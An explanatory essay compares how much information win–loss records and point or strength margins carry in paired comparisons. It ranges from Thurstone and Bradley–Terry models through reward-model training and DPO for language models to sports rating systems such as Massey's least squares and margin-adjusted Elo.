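# Win–loss versus margin information in learning from human comparisons

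## What is recorded when people compare two things?

Paired comparison ranks or scores things that have no natural measuring scale. People compare two items, or two competitors play each other, and someone records the result. Food companies use the method for taste tests, psychologists have used it to grade handwriting, and statisticians use it to rate sports teams. AI developers now use it to teach language models which answers people prefer. In all of these fields, the record can include only the winner, or also how much it won by.

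Suppose a person reads two chatbot answers to a question about a dripping tap. Answer A recommends calling a plumber, and answer B explains how to shut off the water and change the washer. On one form, the person ticks "B is better". On another form with more options, the same person ticks "B is much better". Similarly, the league standings in American football need only the fact that the home team won, while the scoreboard shows that it won 31–10. The first form and the standings hold win–loss data, which carry ordinal information, meaning only the order. The score also carries cardinal information because it gives the size of the difference. "Much better" falls between the two because it indicates a large difference without specifying how large.

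Sports statisticians have long disputed whether it is worth recording the margin as well as the winner and, more recently, so have AI researchers. Both sides start from the same theory of what a comparison measures.

### From wins to latent strength

The theory supposes that every team or answer has a latent strength, an unobserved quality that a rating tries to estimate. The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave the idea a mathematical form in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with the fact that people contradict themselves. Show someone the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions and the verdict may flip. Thurstone's explanation was that the perceived quality of each sample fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer names whichever sample seems better at that moment. In the simplest version the fluctuations are independent and equally wide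 for every item, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (s(A) − s(B)) / √2 )

where s(A) and s(B) are the latent strengths, measured in standard deviations of the fluctuation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The verdict depends only on the sign of the momentary difference, so a single judgement does not record its size. Repeated judgements show how far apart two items are, because the verdict changes often when they are close in quality and rarely when they are not. An item that wins 80% of its comparisons with another lies about 1.19 units above it.

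AI developers mostly use a close relative of this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives the credit for priority to Ernst Zermelo, who seems to have proposed the model in 1929 for chess. Each item has a positive worth w, and

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

If we define the latent strength s as the logarithm of the worth, the same probability becomes the logistic function of the difference in strengths, σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

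Bradley analyses a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters compared version 1 with version 2 on 140 occasions and chose version 2 on 112 of them, or 80%. The model, fitted to all 372 comparisons in the test, gives the two versions worths of 0.108 and 0.519. The predicted chance that a taster chooses version 2 is 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or about 83%. The difference in latent strength is 1.57, and σ(1.57) is again 0.83. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the model can still estimate version 3's chance of winning, at 62%, because tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2.

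According to Bradley, the two models give very similar results in applications, including a test on typewriter carbon paper, but the Bradley–Terry form is easier to extend.

Win–loss data can therefore yield a cardinal scale even though no taster reported how much better one option was. The sizes of the differences are inferred from the win frequencies and an assumption about the shape of the noise. Thurstone acknowledged the role of this assumption, calling the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". The frequencies are harder to interpret when the repeated judgements come from many people. Thurstone thought the method safe for a group unless prejudices for or against some feature split it. An 80% win rate for B might mean that everyone finds B somewhat better and sometimes slips, or that four people in five firmly prefer B and the fifth firmly prefers A, since both produce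 the same win–loss totals.

### How comparisons steer a language model

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to give each answer a numerical score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. The developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer, so that it produces a single number for a question and answer together. It scores both answers in a pair, and the difference between the two rewards is the reward gap. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

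loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

A reward gap of zero gives a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, and pairs the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the adjustment. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten to every reward would not change the loss.

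This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards in place of latent strengths, so reward differences can be converted to differences on the Elo scale used in chess. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the conversion at about 174 Elo points per unit of reward. A reward gap of 1 thus predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The researchers checked such predictions on comparisons not used in training. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons about helpfulness, its accuracy followed the logistic curve very closely. When they added comparisons about harmfulness, the model was slightly under-confident.

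This loss does not use the strength label, which is the rater's statement of how much better one answer is. (A rater is a person who compares two answers and records a judgement; many papers say "annotator".) "B is better" and "B is much better" produce the same number. Bai and colleagues let raters express a strength of preference, but then dropped the comparisons with the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally. Lambert describes this reduction to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice, although some developers have altered the loss to use the label.

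A reward model's scores can steer a language model in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Meta's researchers, in *Llama 2* (2023), also trained the language model on the winning answers. Picking a winner uses only the order of the rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, since rescaling the rewards without changing their order would not change which answer wins.

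Reinforcement learning, the other main route, does use the sizes. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes an answer more or less probable according to how far its reward lies above or below what the model usually earns. To stop the language model from drifting into text on which the reward model is unreliable, developers maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence,

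where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Take a reward gap of 1.57, the same as the difference in strength between the first two products in the taste test. With β = 1, the solution multiplies the odds of the better answer against the worse one by 4.8. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by 23. A reward model that gets the order right and the size wrong will therefore still change what the language model writes.

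Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method is known as direct preference optimization, or DPO. Solving the formula for an answer's reward gives β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that depends only on the question. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's removes that term, and the difference can go straight into the logistic loss. The reward gap is still there, but it is implicit in the language model's probabilities. DPO needs the same data as before: a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

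### Four things called "margin"

Papers on sport and on AI use the word "margin" for different quantities. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) uses it in one discussion of loss functions for both the distance between two rewards and a fixed parameter that this distance should exceed. Lambert also uses the word for both. The names below distinguish these quantities.

| Name | What it is | Where it comes from | Example |
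|---|---|---|---|
| Point margin | The difference in score between two teams in a game | The scoreboard | 21, for a score of 31–10 |
| Strength label | A rater's statement of how much better one answer is | The rater | "much better" |
| Reward gap | The difference between the rewards that a model gives to two answers | The reward model | 1.6, if B scores 2.0 and A scores 0.4 |
| Loss margin | A number that the developer subtracts from the reward gap inside the training loss, so that the gap must exceed it | The developer | 3, for a pair with the label "much better" |

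The strength label and the loss margin are easy to confuse because developers sometimes derive one from the other. The raters for *Llama 2* chose among four labels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and developers at Meta then assigned each label a numerical margin. According to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, one set of values the developers tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such choices are not based on a model of how people assign labels.

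A reward gap is different again because it comes from the trained model. A reward model trained only on win–loss data still produces large gaps for some pairs and small ones for others. A large gap from such a model means that it predicts a lopsided vote, which can happen even if no rater felt strongly.

### A scoreboard and a rater

The point margin and the strength label are the two records that can accompany a result. Both describe the size of a difference, but they arise in different ways, which limits how far findings about one apply to the other.

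Officials count a point margin under rules. A touchdown is always worth six points, and two people who watched the same game will agree that it ended 31–10, though they may disagree about what the 21 points show if the last two touchdowns came against reserves. A strength label is a judgement, and there is nothing to check it against. Thurstone argued in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that no objective criterion exists for whether a comparative judgement is correct, so the proportions that go into the formula only show how many judgements were alike. People also disagree about which answer is better. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the company's raters agreed on this only about 63% of the time.

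To give a strength label, a rater has to decide which item is better and also where "better" ends and "much better" begins. Raters may place this threshold differently. The scales also differ. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* contrasts a five-option scale that allows a tie with the eight-option scale of Anthropic's early work, which forces a choice of direction. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets use seven options. One step on a scale need not mean the same as one step on another, or even the same as the next step on the same scale.

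Teams also control their own margins. A team that leads by 21 points can keep its best players on the field and try to score more, or it can rest them and run down the clock. This choice changes the margin but not the winner. For two answers about a dripping tap, a third party reports the margin and usually has no stake in which answer wins. Raters do have a stake in their own time and pay, so I expect carelessness and habit to affect their labels more than strategy does. The answers can still influence the margin, though, because a language model in training shifts towards whatever kind of answer earns a higher reward, and some of those answers may impress raters more than they should.

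Thurstone's method depends on repetition. A sports team plays many games in a season, often against opponents that have also played each other, and some human feedback has the same structure. In the chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues describe, members of the public vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, and 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. The competitors there are whole language models, but when a developer trains a reward model they are single answers, and a rater typically compares each answer with one other answer, once. N answers then produce N/2 comparisons, far fewer than the classical theory requires for estimating N separate strengths.

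The shortage is worse than it looks from the count. Bradley notes that the classical model needs a connected design, in which every group of items has been compared at least once with items outside it. Versions 3 and 4 in the taste test met this condition through their common opponents. Two answers that raters have compared only with each other fail it, and because one of them has won every time, the estimated difference in their strength is infinite.

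Reward models get around this by learning which features of a text go with winning, rather than estimating each answer separately. Those features recur across thousands of pairs. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting how a new team will do from its line-up or funding before it has played. The method works well enough to train useful models, but the size of any one reward gap is inferred from other pairs. For the two answers about the tap, the box the rater ticked is the only direct evidence of how far apart they are.

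## How much more does a margin tell us than a win?

Suppose the person comparing the two answers about the tap could write down exactly how much better one of them seemed at that moment. This number would record the full difference, as a football score does, while a tick next to "B is better" records only its sign. How much information the tick leaves out depends on how much the difference varies from one occasion to the next.

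Let d be the difference in latent strength between two teams, measured in points. If the teams could play each other thousands of times under the same conditions, d would be the average point margin. A single game gives

margin = d + noise,

and the simplest assumption is that the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The stronger team wins unless the noise outweighs its advantage, so its chance of winning is Φ(d/s). This is Thurstone's formula again, with s in place of √2.

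### The information in one game

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, in this case d. It is the squared slope of the logarithm of the observation's probability as d changes, averaged over all possible outcomes. Information adds up across independent games, and after many games the variance of the best estimate of d is close to one divided by the total information.

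For a margin m, the log-probability is −(m − d)² / (2s²) plus a constant. Its slope with respect to d is (m − d)/s², and the average square of that slope is 1/s², which does not depend on d. A margin therefore carries the same information whether the teams are equal or badly mismatched.

For a result without a score, there are only two possibilities. The log-probability of a win is log Φ(d/s), with slope φ(d/s) / (s Φ(d/s)), where φ is the height of the normal curve. A loss has slope −φ(d/s) / (s (1 − Φ(d/s))). Squaring the two slopes, weighting each by its probability and dividing the total by 1/s² gives the share of the score's information that the result retains:

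share = φ(d/s)² / [ Φ(d/s) (1 − Φ(d/s)) ].

For equal teams the share is 2/π, or 0.64. It drops to 0.44 when d = s and to 0.13 when d = 2s.

To turn these shares into points, we need a value for s. Stern (1991), in *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game*, compared final margins in three National Football League seasons from the early 1980s with the bookmakers' point spreads, which are forecasts of the margin. The differences between margin and spread were close to normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation slightly below 14 points. With s = 14, the formula gives these values:

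| Advantage of the stronger team | Its chance of winning | Share of the information in the result alone | Results worth one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 7 points | 69% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 14 points | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 28 points | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |

The share falls for mismatched teams because the favourite almost always wins. A 28-point favourite wins 98% of the time and a 40-point favourite more than 99%, so one win–loss result barely helps to tell them apart, though their average margins differ by 12 points.

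If a team plays 17 games against opponents that are as strong as it is, and their strength is already known, we can estimate the team's strength from the scores with a standard error of 3.4 points. With only wins and losses, the standard error is 4.3 points, and the team would have to play about 27 games to bring it down to 3.4.

These figures are approximate. Stern's 14 points include the errors in the point spreads as forecasts, so the noise in the games themselves is a little smaller. According to the football statistics site nfelo, scoring in threes and sevens also makes some margins much more common than a smooth curve would suggest. A more precise estimate of strength may not predict many more winners. Wolfson and Koopmeiners (2015), in *Who's good this year?*, found that margins improved predictions slightly in professional football and hardly at all in basketball.

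Under normal noise, a yes-or-no record of a game can carry at most 64% of the information in the score. Kipnis and Duchi (2019) prove this in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* for the general problem of estimating an average when each measurement supplies one bit. Reaching the limit requires a question whose dividing line is at the true value. "Did the home team win?" puts the line at zero, which is ideal for equal teams. For a 28-point favourite, a better question is whether the team won by more than 28, as people who bet on the spread ask. The answer carries 64% of the score's information, compared with 13% for the plain result.

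Kipnis and Duchi show that adjusting the dividing line once, based on a rough early estimate, is enough to reach the limit in the long run. When a rater just picks the better answer, though, the line stays at zero, so the only way to keep the choices informative is to pair answers of similar quality.

### Other kinds of noise

The 64% figure is for normally distributed noise. The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise, which has slightly heavier tails. Under that model the share is 3P(1 − P), where P is the stronger side's chance of winning. For Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and still heavier tails, the share is (1 − P)/P. The next table compares the three distributions at the same chances of winning.

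| Stronger side's chance of winning | Normal noise | Logistic noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 75% | 100% |
| 69% | 58% | 64% | 45% |
| 84% | 44% | 40% | 19% |
| 98% | 13% | 7% | 2% |

Under Laplace noise, the result carries 100% of the margin's information when the teams are equal, because the slope of the log-probability has the same size for every margin. A margin one point above d is as strong a reason to raise the estimate as a margin thirty points above it, so only the side of d on which the margin falls matters. When the teams are equal, d is zero and the side is simply who won. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (Cabral Farias and Brossier, 2013), a study of measurements rounded into a few categories, also notes that under Laplace noise a single dividing line at the true value loses no information. When the teams are unequal, the result shows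 which side of zero the margin is on but not always which side of d, and its share of the information falls faster than under normal noise.

The value of a margin is hard to judge from win–loss data. Bradley found that the normal and logistic models give very similar results in applications. Yet for an even match, a win carries 64% of the margin's information under the normal model and 75% under the logistic model. Deciding between these figures requires data on actual margins.

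These shares also assume that the analyst makes the best use of the margin. Many ratings average the margins, which is best for normal noise but not for logistic or Laplace noise. Under logistic noise, the wins in an even match are 82% as informative as the average margin. Under Laplace noise, they are twice as informative as the average margin, because the average gives too much weight to a few blowouts. A rating based on average margins can therefore be worse than one based on wins, even when every score is accurate.

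### How many categories are enough?

The strength labels "much better", "better", "worse" and "much worse" divide the possible differences into four categories separated by thresholds. David Cox (1957) posed the general problem of how to group observations to keep as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for the normal distribution.

The calculation extends the one for wins. For each category, take the slope of its probability as d changes, square it, divide by the probability and add up the results. For equal teams and normal noise, the best thresholds give these shares:

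| Categories | Share of the information | Thresholds, in multiples of s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0 |
| 3 | 81% | ±0.61 |
| 4 | 88% | 0, ±0.98 |
| 6 | 94% | 0, ±0.66, ±1.45 |
| 8 | 97% | 0, ±0.50, ±1.05, ±1.75 |

In football, the outer thresholds for four categories fall at 13.7 points, or about two touchdowns. A record of only which team won and whether it won by at least two touchdowns would keep 88% of the information in the scores about two equal teams. Two strength labels in each direction are thus enough to recover about two-thirds of the information lost by recording only the choice. The four labels in each direction that Meta used for *Llama 2* could in principle keep 97%.

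Adding more categories soon stops helping. Cabral Farias and Brossier show that with many categories, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to the inverse square of their number, so doubling the categories cuts it to about a quarter. They also find that evenly spaced thresholds do only slightly worse than the best ones.

Labels help most with lopsided pairs. With the thresholds that are best for equal teams, four categories keep 78% of the information at d = s, compared with 44% for a win. At d = 2s, they keep 45%, compared with 13% for a win. Other thresholds would work better for these pairs, but choosing them depends on knowing d, which the comparison is supposed to measure.

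Badly placed thresholds waste much of the benefit. If raters say "much better" only when the difference exceeds 2s, they will rarely use that label for an even pair, and the four categories keep 75% of the information instead of 88%. If they say it whenever the difference exceeds a quarter of s, the categories again keep 75%, because most choices are then labeled "much better". The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the thresholds, or can estimate them from many comparisons, and that all raters share them.

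Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat a label as a statement about the share of people who would prefer an answer. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would choose that answer. They assume only that labels are right on average, so if 80% of people prefer answer B, the labels for B must average 0.8. Under that assumption, they prove that a finer scale never increases the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity means less risk that a reward model will learn random quirks in its training data.

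The theorem does not determine the size of the improvement, which could be anything from nothing to a great deal. For the pair in which 80% prefer B, a simple vote is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. On a five-point scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, raters could satisfy the assumption by answering 0.75 four times out of five and 1 the rest of the time. The variance would then be 0.01, making one label as informative as 16 votes. Raters who used only the ends of the scale could also satisfy the assumption, but their labels would be no more informative than votes.

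The 16-fold gain is much larger than anything in the table of categories because it depends on each rater already knowing roughly what the whole population thinks. In the earlier calculation, a rater perceives one noisy difference and rounds it, so the label cannot be more accurate than the perception. The earlier calculation seems closer to what happens when someone reads two answers and ticks a box.

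### When the reported size is unreliable

A scoreboard adds no error of its own, but a person who has to put a number on a difference may well add some. Suppose a rater's report equals the momentary difference plus independent noise with standard deviation t. If the analyst treats the report as a measured difference and averages it with others, its variance is s² + t² and it carries information 1/(s² + t²). A plain choice between equal items carries 0.64/s², without the extra noise. The choice is better when

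s² + t² > (π/2) s², that is, when t > 0.76s.

For equal items, asking for the margin stops being worthwhile when the reporting error reaches about three-quarters of the existing noise. For lopsided pairs, it stays worthwhile with much larger errors, because the choice alone provides little information. The break-even error is 1.13s when d = s and 2.6s when d = 2s.

The calculation applies when the reported size of the difference replaces the choice, as it does when raters score each answer separately and the analyst subtracts one score from the other. If raters choose an answer and then add a label such as "much better", the data still include the choice. An analyst who knows how noisy the labels are can give them little weight and never do worse than with choices alone. Treating every "much better" as an exact quantity can give worse results.

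Time can tip the balance even when the reports are accurate. If reporting a size takes c times as long as choosing, the same budget buys c choices for every report, and for equal items choices are better when

c × (1 + t²/s²) > π/2, or about 1.57.

With no reporting error, collecting a size is worthwhile if it takes at most 57% longer than collecting a choice. If t is half of s, the limit drops to 26%. An accurate four-category label keeps 88% of the information in an exact size, so its limit is 39%.

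In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) measured the errors and times of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned 100 people at random to two versions of each of seven tasks. In one version, workers gave a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities. In the other, they saw two items and chose the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had rated higher.

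Choices derived from numbers contained more errors than direct choices in six of the seven tasks. The two would be about equally accurate if people chose by forming two numbers and comparing them. When the workers judged the areas of circles, 17% of the derived choices were wrong, against 6% of the direct ones. For the pitch of piano notes, the figures were 29% and 20%. The exception was rating advertising taglines, which have no correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between workers instead. Giving numbers also took longer in every task. It took 1.4 times as long for the taglines and more than 1.57 times as long for the other six tasks, with a maximum of 2.3 times for the ages.

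The ratios show that the extra noise in the break-even calculation is real, and that a number someone gives can be a worse guide to their preference than a simple choice. They do not show that strength labels are too slow, because these workers scored single items, while a strength label describes the difference within a pair, which may be easier to judge.

For three tasks, Shah and colleagues then estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. The choices gave half the squared error of the numbers for city distances, and 13% less for piano notes. For counting spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer had been almost equally accurate, the numbers did about 2% better, well within the uncertainty. The large gap for distances is surprising, because choices derived from the numbers had been wrong only slightly more often than direct choices, 20% of the time against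 17%. A likely reason is that the estimate averaged the numbers, so a few wild guesses could shift it a lot without affecting the order much.

Their theory shows that more data does not change which method is better. With either method, the squared error falls in proportion to the number of judgements, so a method that is ahead after 1,000 judgements will still be ahead after 100,000. Which method is ahead depends only on the noise levels and the range of strengths. The bounds are too loose to locate the break-even point exactly. An earlier version of the paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), suggests trying both methods on a few items with known answers and comparing the noise before collecting the rest.

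### Reading the size from how often each side wins

Thurstone's method estimates the size of a difference from the frequency of upsets. With s = 14, a team that beats another in 69% of their games is 7 points better. This is possible only because results are noisy. If the better team always won, a one-point advantage and a fifty-point advantage would produce the same win–loss record.

Analysts need repeated comparisons to read sizes in this way, and they need a great many when the differences are large. A team that is 28 points better than each of its 17 opponents has a 68% chance of winning all 17 games. If it does, the estimate of its strength from wins alone is infinite, as it is for two answers compared only with each other. The 17 scores would still give its advantage to within about 3.4 points. The figure of 7.6 results per score for such a team is therefore a long-run average, and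 it overstates how much a short record of wins tells us.

Reward models have the same problem when they predict a lopsided vote. Sun and colleagues show that an error in a predicted win rate p produces an error about 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. A one-percentage-point error shifts the gap by 0.04 when the win rate is near 50%, but by 0.5 when it is near 98%. They conclude that raters should compare answers that are fairly close in quality.

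Intermediate items can make up for a lack of close matches. Suppose one item is better than another by 3s. In 100 direct comparisons the weaker one will probably never win, so the results will not show whether the difference is 3s or 10s. If the comparisons are instead split among neighbouring pairs in a chain, with two items spaced evenly between the original two, the better item in each pair wins 84% of the time, which leaves enough upsets to estimate each difference. The sum of the three estimates has a standard error of about 0.45s. With margins, 100 direct comparisons would measure the difference to within 0.1s.

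Long chains are generally a poor design because the errors of all the links add up. Shah and colleagues compared different ways to spread a fixed number of comparisons over a set of items. The total squared error grows with the square of the number of items when every pair is compared equally often, but it can grow at least as fast as the cube when each item is compared only with its neighbours in a line, or when a single pair links two groups. In theory, the designs rank in the same order for margins, so recording the size of each difference does not make up for a badly linked set of comparisons.

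Even unlimited win–loss comparisons cannot distinguish a small difference with little noise from a large difference with a lot of noise, because the win rate depends on the ratio d/s. A league with 7-point differences and 14 points of noise would have the same standings, on average, as one with 14-point differences and 28 points of noise.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out this ambiguity for language models. In their model, each question has its own noise level q, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

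σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / q ).

Multiplying all the rewards for a question and its noise level q by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. For example, the better answer to a question about medicine doses might lead by a reward of 1, with a noise level of 1. The better response to a request for a poem might lead by 3, but with a noise level of 3 because tastes vary. Raters will choose the better answer 73% of the time in both cases, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which fixes the noise level at 1, will push the model towards a reward gap of 1 for both.

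If the noise were the same for every question, the ambiguity would be harmless, like the choice between metres and feet. When the noise varies, reward gaps from different questions are in different units. This doesn't matter when a developer picks the best of several answers to one question, but it affects how strongly reinforcement learning optimizes the answers to one question compared with another.

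Point margins resolve the ambiguity because their average over repeated games shows d and their spread shows s. Strength labels do so only if "much better" means the same difference in reward on every question. If raters raise their thresholds in proportion to the noise, so that they require a bigger difference before calling one poem much better than another, the labels will also come out the same.

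Khorasani and colleagues work out when labels with a fixed meaning are enough to determine the noise level, q. They give each label a known loss margin, subtract it from the reward gap and divide the result by q. They then ask whether knowing these values exactly would reveal q. For example, a person might compare three answers to one question and judge that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a loss margin of 1. Adding the values for the first two pairs and subtracting the value for the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q, which gives q. If the third loss margin is 2, the loss margins cancel too, and any q fits after a suitable change to the rewards. In general, q remains undetermined whenever each answer can be assigned a number so that every loss margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two answers compared.

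That is always possible for a single pair, and most questions in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one. They therefore train a small network on all the comparisons to predict noise from a question's features, rather than estimating the noise of each question separately. They caution that the network's output may also reflect errors in the models they used to fit it.

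## Do point margins predict future games better than wins?

If the noise in football scores is normally distributed, one final score gives at least as much information as 1.6 win–loss results. Real scores are messier, so statisticians test point margins by rating the same teams from wins and from margins, then checking which ratings better predict games left out of the calculation. Margins have helped in college football and college basketball, a little in the National Football League (NFL), and hardly at all in the National Basketball Association (NBA). How much they help also depends on how the rating uses them.

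### Least squares

The most direct method treats each game as an equation in which the difference between two teams' ratings equals the point margin. Kenneth Massey set it out in 1997, and it still carries Massey's name. The equations usually contradict one another, so the analyst chooses the ratings r that minimise

Σ ( r(winner) − r(loser) − point margin )².

Suppose three football teams play each other once. A beats B by 3 points, A beats C by 7, and B beats C by 35. The first two scores suggest that B should beat C by only 4. Setting the slope of the sum with respect to A's rating to zero gives

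2r(A) − r(B) − r(C) = 3 + 7.

Only differences between ratings matter, so we can require the three ratings to add up to zero. The left side then becomes 3r(A), so A's rating is 10/3, or about 3.3. The same steps give the ratings of B and C. To rate the teams from wins alone, we replace every margin with 1.

| Team | Wins–losses | Rating from wins | Rating from point margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–0 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
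| B | 1–1 | 0 | 10.7 |
| C | 0–2 | −0.67 | −14.0 |

Ranking by wins puts A first, but the margins make B a 7-point favourite in a rematch with A, even though A won their last game. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order as the wins, but it gives no finite ratings because A never lost and C never won.

Such reversals can occur with margins smaller than 35 points. The lecture slides *Sports Ranking In Practice and In Principle* contain a ten-game example with five teams, in which least squares ranks a team with two wins and two losses first. A team with three wins and one loss won by 3, 5 and 6 points but lost by 25, so it ranks fourth, behind a team that won only once.

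Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the rating. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) distinguishes the "best" team, which is most likely to win in the future, from the "most deserving" team, which has the strongest record so far. Team A has a good claim to be the most deserving of the three even if B is the best.

David Harville tested least-squares forecasts on college basketball in 2003. He used more than 4,000 regular-season games to forecast the margins of 93 postseason games in 2000, according to Beaudoin and Duchesne's *Prediction of the margin of victory only from team rankings* (2017). His typical error was smaller than the betting line's, although he acknowledged that this could be a fluke of one year's data.

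No rating can forecast individual games closely. Beaudoin and Duchesne found that margins in college basketball varied with a standard deviation of about 11 points even among games with the same pair of home and visitor rankings.

### Adding margins to Elo

Massey's method gives an old game the same weight as a recent one unless the analyst adds weights. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, change after each game and gradually forget the past:

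new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the team's rating minus its opponent's. K sets the size of the rating changes.

In 2014 Nate Silver of the news site FiveThirtyEight built a version of Elo for the NFL that also uses point margins. Paine (2015), in *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!*, reprints Silver's explanation. K is 20, and the formula multiplies it by the natural logarithm of one plus the margin. A bigger win moves the ratings more, but each additional touchdown matters less than the one before.

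The multiplier creates a problem that ordinary Elo does not have. Take a team rated 250 points above its opponent, which FiveThirtyEight translates into a 10-point favourite. It has an 81% chance of winning. Without margins, it gains 0.19K for a win and loses 0.81K for a loss, so its expected change is

0.81 × 0.19K − 0.19 × 0.81K = 0.

A team's rating should not change on average, because otherwise we could have predicted the change and made it before the game. When the update depends on margins, a favourite's expected gain from winning and expected loss from losing no longer cancel, because favourites win by more than they lose by. In the normal model with 14 points of noise, a 10-point favourite's average winning margin is about 16 points and its average losing margin is about 8. If every win and loss had these margins, the natural logarithms of the margin plus one would be 2.83 and 2.20,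 and the favourite's rating would rise by about 2 points per game even though it was playing as expected.

FiveThirtyEight's correction reduces the multiplier when a favourite wins and increases it when an underdog wins:

multiplier = ln(point margin + 1) × 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.001 × (winner's rating − loser's rating)).

The second factor is 0.90 when the 250-point favourite wins and 1.13 when it loses. The upward drift in the example falls from 2 points per game to 0.2. The favourite gains 4.8 rating points for winning by 3 and 10.6 for winning by 21, while the underdog gains 25 for winning by 3.

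Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, object that the multiplier has no obvious form. FiveThirtyEight could have used a square root, for instance, and would then have needed a different correction. Ingram (2021), in *How to extend Elo*, supplies some of the missing theory. He shows that Elo approximates Bayesian updating of a team's strength, then derives versions that include margins. According to Szczecinski (2022), in *G-Elo*, Ingram's derivation connects the size of the update to the margin through an explicit model in which margins follow a normal distribution.

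### Sorting margins into categories

Szczecinski takes a different approach and sorts the margins into ordered categories. For the NFL, one version has a big loss, a narrow loss, a draw, a narrow win and a big win, with the line between narrow and big at 10 points. The probability of category h is proportional to

10^( a(h) + b(h) × D/σ ),

where D is again the rating difference and σ sets the scale of the ratings. The constant a(h) reflects how common the category is, and b(h) reflects how strongly it depends on the difference in strength. With only two categories, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

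The update has the same form as Elo's, but the result can take five values. A big win counts as 1, a narrow win as 0.70, a draw as 0.5, a narrow loss as 0.30 and a big loss as 0. The expected result is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. A strong favourite can therefore lose rating points by winning narrowly, which never happens in FiveThirtyEight's system.

The value of 0.70 for a narrow win comes from home advantage. In five NFL seasons from 2009, home teams won by more than 10 points in 26.2% of games and away teams in 16.6%. Home teams won narrowly in 31.1% of games and away teams in 25.9%. Playing at home raised the odds of a big win over a big loss by a factor of 1.58, but raised the odds of a narrow win over a narrow loss by a factor of only 1.20. On a logarithmic scale, the second effect is 40% of the first. If a big loss is −1 and a big win is 1, a narrow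 win is therefore 0.40, which becomes 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This calculation needs no knowledge of the individual teams, but it fails in a competition without home advantage. Szczecinski also estimated the values by fitting the model to the games. The fitted values usually gave slightly worse predictions of later NFL seasons, perhaps because they were overfitted to chance results in the earlier seasons.

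### A separate rating for each margin

Moreland and Superdock keep the ordinary Elo update but change the definition of a win. A team "wins" at handicap n if it finishes more than n points ahead, so a 31–10 score counts as a win for the home team at a handicap of 20 and as a loss at 21. They run the system separately for every reasonable value of n.

Each team has one rating for giving n points and another for receiving them. The chance that it wins by more than n is

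Φ( (team's rating when giving n − opponent's rating when receiving n) / 300 ).

A handicap gives one team an advantage, so teams cannot all start at the usual rating of 1500. Suppose an average team has a 16% chance of beating another average team by more than 14 points. The formula then gives a rating difference of −300, so the two ratings start at 1350 and 1650.

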